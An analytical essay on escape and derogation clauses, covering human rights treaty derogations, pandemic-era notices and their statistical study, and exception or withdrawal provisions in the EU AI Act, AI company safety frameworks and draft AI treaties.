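### What other states can learn from a notice

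According to McBride's *Compliance with the standards of the European Convention on Human Rights*, a notice must contain enough information for the other states and the court to understand the nature and extent of the derogation. Türkiye's notice of July 2016 said only that its measures "may involve" a derogation, and named no articles. Türkiye later sent the texts of its decrees, but readers had to work out which rights each one affected. It could easily have been more specific, since it listed thirteen articles in its parallel notice to the United Nations, under a treaty that requires states to name the provisions they are suspending.

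If a notice doesn't specify which rights are suspended, the government can wait until someone complains before deciding which ones it meant. Ukraine's 2015 notice was specific enough that another government could check whether the courts in Luhansk had really stopped working, or object if Ukrainian police held someone for 30 days in Kyiv. Successive notices also let other states follow changes, so when Ukraine dropped five articles from its derogation in 2024, they could ask why it still needed to derogate from the rest.

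A court can also hold a government to the reason it gave for a derogation. After the Paris attacks of 2015, France told the Council of Europe that its state of emergency was meant to prevent further terrorism. It then used its emergency powers to confine two activists to their homes during a climate summit. In *Domenjoud* (2024) the court held that France had not shown how confining one of them helped to fight terrorism, so the derogation did not cover that confinement.

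A detailed notice is not necessarily candid. Ukraine's 2022 notice probably listed more articles than it needed to, since lawyers drafting in the first days of an invasion have good reason to include too much. If so, dropping an article from the list that the government had never relied on would have made little difference to it. The details help mainly if someone uses them, and there is no sign that any other state has challenged Ukraine's derogation.

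The court has hardly examined it either. In *Khlebik* (2017), a prisoner complained that his appeal had stalled because his case file was in territory outside government control. Neither side raised the derogation, so the court did not consider it. It applied the ordinary right to a fair trial and found no violation, because the authorities had done what they could. McBride found no case law on exceptional wartime restrictions of the kind Ukraine has adopted. *Article 15* (European Court of Human Rights, 2026) includes no Ukrainian case among its selected recent rulings.

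This gap matters even though the war is real. Ukraine has barred most men of military age from leaving the country, and Ukrainian law forbade elections under martial law, so President Zelensky stayed in office after his term would have ended in May 2024. There are strong practical reasons for both policies. But a court may one day have to decide whether the war still strictly requires them, and the people they affect now will not benefit from that ruling for years.

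### Was the court too late?

The best defence of the Strasbourg court is that its forty-six judges could not have examined 125,000 dismissals themselves. MLSA reports that Türkiye already accounts for about 40 percent of the court's cases. National remedies can also succeed, and in the cases of Altan and Alpay the rulings of Türkiye's Constitutional Court gave the Strasbourg court a firm basis for its own. If the Strasbourg court had refused from the start to trust Turkish judges, it might have weakened those who were willing to rule against the government.

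Limited capacity explains why thousands of people had to wait, but not why the first ruling on their problem came so late. One judgment in December 2025 covered 1,436 applicants because *Yalçınkaya* had already settled the law. The court therefore needed only one early test case on ByLock and one on the dismissals. It ruled on Alpay within two years, which suggests that it can move quickly when it gives a case priority.

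The exhaustion rule also assumes that national judges are free to rule against their government. In the first days of the emergency, the Turkish authorities suspended or arrested a large share of judges, which gave the rest good reason to be cautious. In 2026 the Grand Chamber found structural shortcomings in the independence of the Turkish judiciary, ten years after Mercan had raised a similar doubt. The court could have required detainees and dismissed officials to try the national remedies for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and then heard a few test cases even if national proceedings were still pending. Türkiye would still have had the first chance to correct its mistakes, but it would have gained less from delay.

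How much a government keeps of what it gains from an emergency measure depends on whether a later ruling can undo the measure. A state can reinstate a dismissed teacher and compensate a former prisoner for lost years, however inadequately. But Türkiye held two national votes during the emergency. In April 2017 a narrow majority approved constitutional amendments that greatly strengthened the presidency, and in June 2018 Erdoğan won election to the more powerful office. Selahattin Demirtaş, a leader of the main pro-Kurdish party, was in prison for both campaigns and ran against Erdoğan from his cell. In December 2020 the Grand Chamber found that his detention had pursued the hidden purpose of stifling pluralism, and it noted the timing of the two votes, but its ruling could not change either result. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers was still calling for his release in September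 2026, according to its *Selahattin Demirtaş (No. 2) group v. Turkey* (2026).

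## Who derogates and what follows: the pandemic and the statistical record

Political scientists have compared hundreds of emergencies that never reached court, including many in which a government restricted rights without notifying its treaty partners. Their data can help show whether governments that formally justify an emergency behave better than those that do not.

Most of this research concerns the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty with 173 parties. Its escape clause closely resembles Article 15 of the European Convention but also requires a state to name the provisions it is suspending. A committee of experts reviews derogations but cannot issue binding judgments.

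### Voters, judges and notices

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, found 586 derogation notices that 33 states had filed under the Covenant and the European and American human rights conventions. Peru alone filed 264, because its constitution limits an emergency to 60 days unless the government declares it again, and it filed notices on that schedule.

Coders read the US State Department's human rights reports for 1976 to 2007 to find emergencies that states had not notified. They recorded civil wars, terrorism, unrest and natural disasters, whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Counting each country once a year, they identified 1,193 cases in which a state bound by at least one of the treaties faced an emergency. States had derogated in only about 20 percent of them.

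Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that governments derogate mainly to reassure people at home. Suppose a government announces that it will restrict public assemblies in one region for twelve months because of violent demonstrations. Voters and judges may give it the benefit of the doubt at first, but they can later check whether it restricted other rights, acted in other regions or continued beyond twelve months. A government that fears neither voters nor judges gains little from announcing such limits.

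The data partly support this argument. The researchers counted a country as a stable democracy if it scored highly on a standard democracy index that year and in each of the previous five. They also recorded whether it had a court that could rule on the executive's actions. Each feature roughly doubled the odds of a derogation. The table converts their estimates for each combination of the two features into odds relative to stable democracies with such a court, which are set at 1.

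| | Court can rule on the executive | No such court |
|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Other regimes | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Among countries without such a court, the difference between stable democracies and other regimes is too uncertain to interpret. Elections therefore seem to encourage derogation mainly where judges can also act. But the court measure shows only whether a court with this power exists, not whether its judges are free to use it.

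Foreign pressure made no measurable difference. States were no more or less likely to derogate if they received more aid from the United States and the European Union, traded more with them, or had joined more human rights treaties. Under trade agreements, by contrast, foreign exporters do most of the checking.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues also expected unaccountable governments to file uninformative notices. Stable democracies did name the suspended rights about 10 percentage points more often than other derogating states, and stated an expected duration about 7 points more often. But across all derogating states, an average of 89 percent of notices named the rights and 86 percent gave a duration. With a gap of only 10 points, most notices from undemocratic governments must have named the rights too, although the article describes weakly accountable governments as generally giving no information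 about the rights they restrict. A detailed notice is therefore weak evidence of honesty, even if a vague one may be a warning sign.

The theory explains serial derogators, defined as states that derogate for at least five years in a row, less well. It predicts that stable democracies with strong courts will avoid serial derogation, because voters and judges should eventually tire of an endless emergency. In the data, neither stable democracy nor strong courts reliably predicted how long a derogation lasted, but the level of political violence did. Five countries with both features derogated serially: Colombia, Israel, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and Venezuela.

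Some of these cases have reasonable explanations. Colombia's notices in the early 1990s responded to separate crises. Türkiye suspended several rights in ten south-eastern provinces in 1990 and had restored all but one by May 1992. But the researchers suggest that voters tolerate long emergencies aimed at foreigners or people in remote regions. Britain's detention of foreign suspects after 2001 and Türkiye's derogation for provinces with a Kurdish majority both fit this explanation. If they are right, voters are a poor check on emergency powers that most of them do not expect to face.

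### Does giving notice restrain a government?

Neumayer's *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (2013) used data for 1981 to 2008 to examine how governments behaved after notifying a derogation from the Covenant. Autocracies increased their violations of both the rights that states may suspend and the rights they may not. Regimes between autocracy and democracy increased their violations of some rights in each group. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. Neumayer concluded that the Covenant fails to protect people where they need it most.

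Governments choose whether to notify, and those that do may already have been less likely to abuse their powers. The result for democracies therefore does not prove that notification restrains them.

Suppose there are 100 emergencies, 50 in countries with active courts and 50 in countries without them. Governments abuse their powers in 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, whether or not they file a notice. If governments file notices in 20 of the first group and 5 of the second, abuse occurs in 5 of the 25 notified emergencies (20 percent) and 30 of the other 75 (40 percent). Abuse is half as common in the notified emergencies, although filing a notice did not change any government's behaviour.

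The same problem affects the result for autocracies. An autocrat facing a rebellion may torture more prisoners whether or not he notifies the United Nations of a derogation, so a rise in violations during a derogation does not show that the derogation caused it or that the notice had no effect. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to compare governments that filed a notice with similar governments that did not file one in similar emergencies.

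A notice could still be useful without restraining anyone. If honest governments notify more often, other states can treat a notice as some evidence of honesty, just as an employer might value a degree even if the applicant learned nothing while earning it. But this works only while dishonest governments don't file. Notices take little effort to write, and if states that filed them began to receive gentler treatment, governments with weak excuses would have a reason to file too.

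### The pandemic notices

COVID-19 made it easier to compare states than most earlier emergencies had, because nearly every government faced the same disease within a few months. Few states had derogated over disease before, though Georgia cited avian flu in 2006 and Guatemala cited swine flu in 2009.

*COVID-19 restrictions on human rights in the light of the case-law* (Jovičić, 2020) records that ten of the 47 states in the European Convention notified a derogation in March and April 2020. They were Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom also ordered most people to stay at home but did not derogate.

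The pattern was similar elsewhere. *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties* (Helfer, 2021) reports that by early May 2020, 12 of the 24 parties to the American Convention had given notice of a suspension, but only 14 of the 173 parties to the Covenant had done so. *Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) reports that over 100 countries declared emergencies during the pandemic, while fewer than 30 filed derogations.

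The European notices covered similar restrictions but listed different rights. Albania, Latvia and North Macedonia suspended the rights to private life, assembly, property, education and free movement. Georgia added the right to liberty, and Estonia added both liberty and the right to a fair trial. Moldova named only assembly, education and movement. Some differences may reflect different measures, but others probably reflect how cautious each government's lawyers were. Jovičić writes only that Armenia's government "appears to be limiting" movement, property, assembly and the press.

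Twenty-three states derogated from the Covenant. Two of them, Guatemala and Peru, filed 35 of the 92 notices that Chaudhry and colleagues list for January 2020 to June 2021, though they count 115 elsewhere in the same paper. Fifteen notices named no article of the treaty. Notices with a time limit lasted 41 days on average, and 15 states renewed theirs.

These states do not fit the earlier profile of stable democracies with strong courts. Comstock (2026), in *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, examined about 70,000 country-day observations from January 2020 to February 2021. She found that states that had derogated before were about twice as likely as others to derogate. The chance of a derogation rose by about 30 percent with each public statement by the World Health Organization (WHO), and by about 12 percent with each additional 1,000 deaths worldwide. A country's own cases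 and deaths had no significant effect.

Comstock argues that governments relied on the WHO to judge how serious the danger was. Guatemala cited the WHO's declaration of an international emergency in its first notice, sent in March 2020, days before it confirmed its first case. But the WHO issued many statements when the pandemic was spreading fastest and governments were imposing lockdowns, so its statements may not have influenced those governments. Comstock also found no clear link between derogation and public confidence in the WHO across 40 countries. Guatemala, for example, had one of the lowest levels of confidence and filed the most notices.

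Her results suggest that a pandemic notice revealed little about how badly a country was affected, so other states could not use the notices to judge the severity of an emergency. This does not make the notices dishonest, since a government may sensibly act before a disease arrives.

### What happened to rights afterwards

Chaudhry and colleagues compared derogating and silent states in 139 countries over 69 weeks, from March 2020 to June 2021. They combined weekly records of pandemic restrictions with quarterly ratings of rights violations, and controlled for cases, deaths and past behaviour under the Covenant. For the rights outcomes, they also controlled for the rule of law, civil liberties and the strength of civil society. The table gives the probabilities their models predict for a typical country.

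| Outcome | Derogating states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted gatherings | Nearly 100% | 89 to 91% |
| Closed public transport | 73%, falling to 58% | 23 to 25 points lower |
| Restricted internal movement | Nearly 100%, falling to 54% | 66%, falling to 18% |
| Had no problem with time limits | 86 to 89% | About 66% |

The first three rows show that derogating states restricted people more. Chaudhry and colleagues see this as a sign that these states were sincere in their notifications. One would expect the same pattern if governments used derogations to justify harsher measures than they needed.

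The difference in time limits is the study's best evidence that derogating states behaved better, but domestic law could explain it. A constitution like Peru's, which requires the government to renew an emergency every 60 days, gives each emergency an end date and also leads the government to send frequent notices to the United Nations. The government might have respected those limits even if it had sent no notices.

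The results on other rights are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The analysis found no measurable difference between derogating states and others on the rights that no state may suspend, although the abstract describes derogating states as respecting them. Derogating states were 4 to 5 points more likely to avoid discriminatory measures, with an 82 percent probability that the difference was real, but the gap had disappeared by June 2021. The researchers also found signs of more abusive enforcement in derogating states. They suggest that ministers who sign notices may take treaty limits more seriously than the police who enforce the rules.

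The researchers say their results are not causal. They could not reduce the selection problem by comparing each government with its own earlier behaviour, because the rights ratings changed too little within each country.

*Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Comstock, Heiss and Chaudhry 2024), a companion study, examined whether governments that were weakening democracy used derogations differently. The odds of a derogation were nearly four times as high in countries at high risk of democratic backsliding, with a 93 percent probability that the association was positive. The pattern found earlier, that accountable governments derogate most, seems to have reversed during the pandemic, at least by this measure.

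Among high-risk countries, those that derogated had better records on several rights. They had a nearly 100 percent chance of avoiding discriminatory measures, compared with 45 to 53 percent for those that did not derogate. Their chance of avoiding abusive enforcement altogether was 25 to 45 percent, compared with 16 to 21 percent. But they were more likely to impose major restrictions on the media, with a 96 to 100 percent chance compared with 87 to 92 percent. A government can thus limit one kind of abuse, perhaps sincerely, while making it harder for journalists to report others.

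The backsliding index is based on violations of democratic standards during the pandemic, so the study's finding that high-risk countries violated rights more is partly true by definition. All the high-risk countries that derogated were in Central or South America, so their better results could come from something else they shared, such as the regional human rights system.

Guatemala notified its restrictions early, and Comstock and colleagues judge them generally lawful and proportionate, although in January 2021 it extended its derogation from the American Convention to freedom of expression. India imposed a national lockdown with four hours' notice, stranding migrant workers far from home, and used the restrictions to detain opponents. It never derogated, but its constitution allows a national emergency only for war, external aggression or armed rebellion, so this does not by itself show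 an intention to hide abuse.

### Derogate openly, or rely on ordinary limits?

A state may also stay silent because it believes it does not need to derogate. The European Convention lets governments restrict several rights, including private life and assembly, when the law provides for it and the restriction is necessary to protect health. Jovičić argues that governments need not derogate from such rights, because these limitation clauses already allow wider restrictions in an emergency. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee went further, saying that states must not derogate from the right of peaceful assembly if they can achieve their aims through ordinary restrictions.

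The legal scholar Alan Greene took the opposite view in April 2020 on the blog Strasbourg Observers. He argued that states should use Article 15 openly, and that writers on emergencies had paid too little attention to how emergency powers can protect the legal order. He worried that exceptional measures would become normal. If a government can keep a whole population at home under the ordinary rules, those rules become weaker and stay weaker after the disease has gone. On his account, an open derogation keeps the exception separate, so the usual standard returns when it ends. A poll of the blog's readers on the question was closely divided.

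In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), Cristian Terheş, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Strasbourg court that Romania's 52-day lockdown in the spring of 2020 had deprived him of liberty. The court rejected the complaint as inadmissible because the lockdown did not amount to a deprivation of liberty. The lockdown applied to everyone, and Terheş could leave home at any time of day for various permitted reasons. The authorities did not watch him individually, and he did not claim that they had confined him to a cramped space or cut him off from all social contact. The court therefore did not need to consider whether Romania's derogation was valid.

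The decision gives some support to Greene's concern, because a state that had not derogated could cite it to defend a similar lockdown against a claim under the right to liberty. But Terheş had not relied on the separate right to free movement, which Romania had suspended, so the court did not decide whether the lockdown would have been lawful under that right's ordinary limits.

A Swiss case briefly suggested that the ordinary rules could place demanding limits on a state that had not derogated. Switzerland banned public gatherings in spring 2020 without derogating, and a Geneva trade union association complained. In 2022 a chamber of the court applied the ordinary rules on assembly and found a violation. The Grand Chamber set this ruling aside in 2023 because the association had not first used the remedies available in Switzerland. The court thus left open how much more the ordinary rules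 allow in an emergency when a state has not derogated.

Greene's argument is most persuasive for measures such as confining a whole population to their homes, which few people in 2019 would have considered an ordinary public health restriction. It is weaker for a short ban on large gatherings. But states that rely on ordinary limits could still tell the other parties what they are restricting, where and until when, without suspending any right.

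### Reforms for silence and for abuse

Helfer proposed reforms to derogation in five areas, which he calls embeddedness, engagement, information, timing and scope. Silence and abuse need different remedies, and existing practice suggests which areas of reform could help with each.

Writing derogation rules into national law is the most direct remedy for governments' failure to notify. Helfer found that only Armenia's constitution refers to derogations. He cites a 2018 Dominican law as a rare example of an emergency statute that requires the government to derogate. A government that fails to notify under such a law also breaks its own law, which national judges may be more willing to enforce than a treaty. The Dominican Republic filed six notices under the Covenant during the pandemic. If more countries adopted such laws, researchers could compare how their governments behaved before and after,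 which would be better evidence than comparing governments that chose to notify with those that did not.

Clarifying the scope of derogation would also address the problem of states that file no notice. As long as lawyers disagree about when ordinary limits on rights are enough without derogation, nobody can say how many of the states that filed no notice in 2020 had a duty to do so.

International bodies can contact governments to address both silence about emergency measures and abuse of them. In March 2020 the Council of Europe's Secretary General wrote to Hungary's prime minister about its state of emergency, although Hungary had not derogated. Such letters can reach a government that has told its partners nothing, but the government is free to ignore them.

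Better information and stricter timing mainly address abuse by states that give notice. A state that suspends rights under the American Convention, for example, already has to give the date when the suspension will end, so its citizens know when to object. Neither remedy helps when a state never gives notice, which is the larger gap. In the period that Hafner-Burton and colleagues studied, most notices already named the rights and the duration, but governments derogated in only about a fifth of emergencies.

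If every government had to notify, a notice would no longer help identify the honest ones, because dishonest governments would file too. But each government would have to describe publicly the emergency and the measures it was taking, and judges, journalists and opposition parties could compare that account with the government's actions.

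## Exception and withdrawal clauses in AI rules and draft treaties

The European Union's AI Act comes closest in current AI law to having a reviewed escape clause. It attaches a deadline and a binding decision to a notice similar to a derogation notice under the human rights treaties, whereas those treaties don't require anyone to respond. Most other AI rules, in force or proposed, contain either a standing exception or a right to withdraw permanently.

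### Using an AI system before its assessment

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, normally requires a company to complete a conformity assessment, which checks a system against the Act's requirements, before selling a "high-risk" system. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assist the police or help to run power grids. Article 46 lets a national regulator authorise a particular system before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security, human life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial assets and infrastructure.

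The regulator must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The authorisation therefore waives only the requirement to finish the assessment beforehand, and it lasts only while the company completes that assessment.

In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system at once and request authorisation during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. Discarding the results removes only some of the benefit, since a detective who has learned a suspect's name from the system will still know it.

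The regulator must tell the European Commission and the other member states about each authorisation. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. If one does, the Commission consults the government and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it isn't, the regulator must withdraw it. Unlike in GATT's payments committee, the government under review cannot block the decision. But the notice may leave out sensitive details of police operations, so other governments get the least information about cases they might especially want to challenge.

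A government may not need Article 46, because the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls the Council of Europe's AI convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence. A state relying on the national security exception does not have to notify anyone, give reasons or stop using it by a set date.

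The activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. If a security agency wrongly used AI to put someone under surveillance, that person could therefore still complain to the Strasbourg court under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 3 also lacks the words "which it considers", which the United States relied on to defend its security tariffs, so a state has a weaker claim that it alone can judge whether the exception applies. However, the AI convention creates no court to hear such an argument and leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means.

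### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. The frameworks are voluntary, although GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A company that delays a model to improve its safeguards falls behind if its rivals carry on, so it may want an escape clause that treats their conduct as a shock justifying release from its promise.

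The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer produces a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

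Requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's is a weak limit if the competitor keeps weakening its own. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, with OpenAI at 9 and a careless competitor at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5, and if the competitor then fell to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. The requirement not to increase overall risk might stop OpenAI sooner, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that requirement.

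The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify what evidence Google would need or how far it could lower its protections.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to restrict any model it could not adequately safeguard, even with temporary measures. It would withdraw the model from use, or delete it if the risk was theft. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. A footnote allowed the company to lower these requirements if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections.

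Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive's doubts about making "unilateral commitments" if competitors are "blazing ahead".

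Anthropic wrote in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore rewrote the promise in advance, rather than invoking an exception in response to a shock.

The company still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
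- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These promises reverse the effect of uncertainty. Under the earlier footnote, the duty applied by default, and a rival's carelessness could release Anthropic from it. Now the duty to delay applies only once Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals. If three competitors could show that their models were safe and a fourth revealed nothing, the second promise would not apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

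Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. If the company judges that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, the report must compare its models and protections with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

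The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information important to judging the risk, or if the trust requests it. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the board may decide before they finish.

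Anthropic can pause even when it has not promised to, and says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. The company added a sentence confirming that it can do this in April 2026, after readers had found the text unclear, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

The change mainly harmed Anthropic's reputation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In the company's defence, it had always described the policy as subject to revision, and it published both the new text and its reasons.

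A company that can revise its own commitments has little need for an escape clause. Anthropic's board can change the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Treaties usually require months of notice before a state can withdraw.

### Extraordinary events

Proposed AI treaties mostly borrow their withdrawal clauses from arms control treaties. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. Later treaties repeated the formula with different notice periods. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set six months, and the Treaty on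 the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons sets twelve.

When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President Bush said that the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. As is usual in arms control, the United States could decide for itself whether those threats jeopardised its supreme interests.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It first did so in March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had demanded a special inspection over plutonium that North Korea had not declared. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving, blaming hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It argued that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, so its withdrawal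 would take effect the next day.

Many governments rejected North Korea's withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate and that the United States considers North Korea to be violating the treaty. There are good grounds to object to both the notice and the reasons given. A state that withdraws its notice has arguably cancelled it and would have to start the three-month period again. The "extraordinary events" North Korea cited were also largely the work of the treaty's own inspectors. If a state could cite being caught as an extraordinary event, it could leave the treaty whenever enforcement began.

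The dispute over North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT had little practical effect on its weapons programme. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that did not stop it from building more. Under the NPT, no body is responsible for ruling on a withdrawal, and a state that leaves does not have to hand back the reactors and knowledge it acquired as a member.

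The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is meant to keep states from leaving when they are most tempted to. A withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing state is involved in an armed conflict. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the rule is untested on a government with much to gain by leaving.

Governments sometimes temporarily suspend treaty obligations even when the treaty does not provide for suspension. In 2023 Russia announced it was suspending its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and alleged that the United States had not complied. New START provided for withdrawal on three months' notice but not for suspension. Russia never formally withdrew, and the treaty has since expired.

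### An exit that leaves the chips behind

The fullest draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans until it can be built safely. The coalition would prohibit training any model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. It would also monitor every group of AI chips above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

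The agreement would have no end date. Article XV copies the extraordinary-events formula and requires twelve months' notice, but its other conditions for withdrawal are much harsher than those in arms control treaties. During the notice period, a withdrawing state must help the coalition certify that the state will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after leaving. It must also hand over all its monitored chips and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

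A state that withdrew could still be attacked. Article XII allows members to take "protective actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions can include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes.

Scher and colleagues say these exit conditions go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties, and they cite North Korea as the reason for caution. They also list stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each install switches that could disable the other's chips, or new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. Countries could also place key data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

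On these terms, withdrawal would be useless to a government that wanted to race ahead in AI, because it would have to surrender the chips it needed. It would do better to keep them and break the agreement. A government willing to give up advanced AI entirely could leave lawfully, but it would gain little, because members may keep using monitored chips to run existing AI services. Article XV nearly prohibits withdrawal, but it provides a procedure for the few states that might want to leave peacefully.

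Protective action is an exception, and it has more safeguards against pretexts than withdrawal does. A state must normally try sanctions or other peaceful measures first. When it acts, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement naming the activities it is targeting and the conditions for ending the action. The draft forbids it to use the danger as a pretext to seize territory or change a government. An Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

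The council would initially consist of the United States and China. It would need consensus to order an inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, keeps almost the same withdrawal article but replaces the two-country council with 15 members who decide most questions by majority. By a two-thirds vote, the council could also exempt activities such as safety testing, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exemptions could include supervised training above the limit. Like methyl bromide users, developers would need permission first. The draft does not specify when exemptions would end.

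### Four months' notice

Finke examines how an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI should end. He assumes that China and NATO members join, and that some state outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Until then, a party could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

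Finke derives the four months from one scenario. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about a gigawatt, the size used for leading models, was twelve months, but he chose the fastest time in which anyone had actually built a frontier data centre, which was about four months.

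Suppose a member gives notice on the day the outsider starts building, and the fastest possible build takes four months. With four months' notice, the member would be free just as that build finished. With the twelve months that Scher and colleagues propose, it would be bound for another eight months, which is longer than the seven months by which Finke estimates that American models lead Chinese ones. If the outsider needs a full year to build, however, four months' notice would free the member eight months too early. A member with four months' notice that took two months to discover the construction would be free two months after the fastest build finished.

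Finke acknowledges that the figure would change if construction became faster or if members could monitor computing power in other countries well enough to detect an emerging rival. He also notes that four months is shorter than most such periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers studied.

He rates the extraordinary-events formula, as a condition for relaxing an agreement, high on protecting national sovereignty but low on accuracy and verifiability. A government can invoke it even when the danger from AI has not fallen, and other governments have no clear way to check the claim. He still includes it because he expects states to want it and because an outsider might catch up.

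### A treaty that does not mention escape

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which government safety institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that the developer paused. "Conditional" refers to this trigger for stopping development, not to an escape clause for states.

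The proposal has no provision on withdrawal, suspension or duration. It is an outline rather than a treaty text, so it may be leaving these terms to negotiators. It rejects one exception that several other proposals contain, which would let a joint international laboratory build models more powerful than anyone else is allowed to develop. Ideally the treaty would also cover military AI, without the security exception found in the Council of Europe's convention.

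If states signed a treaty with no exit clause, general treaty law would apply. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party could withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it, and it would have to give at least twelve months' notice. A party could also argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed, but only if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of its consent and radically transformed its remaining obligations. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. A government that foresaw this danger when it signed would have a weaker case.

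The table compares the clauses that let a party out. Only the AI Act's is a temporary escape with outside review.

| Clause | Who decides | Reasons owed | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | National regulator, then the Commission if there is an objection | Exceptional public need | Results discarded if an urgent use is refused | Until the assessment is complete |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | The state | None | None | No limit |
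| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leaders | Public announcement and supporting information | Must stay safer than the rival | No stated limit |
| Google, February 2025 | The company | None specified | None specified | No stated limit |
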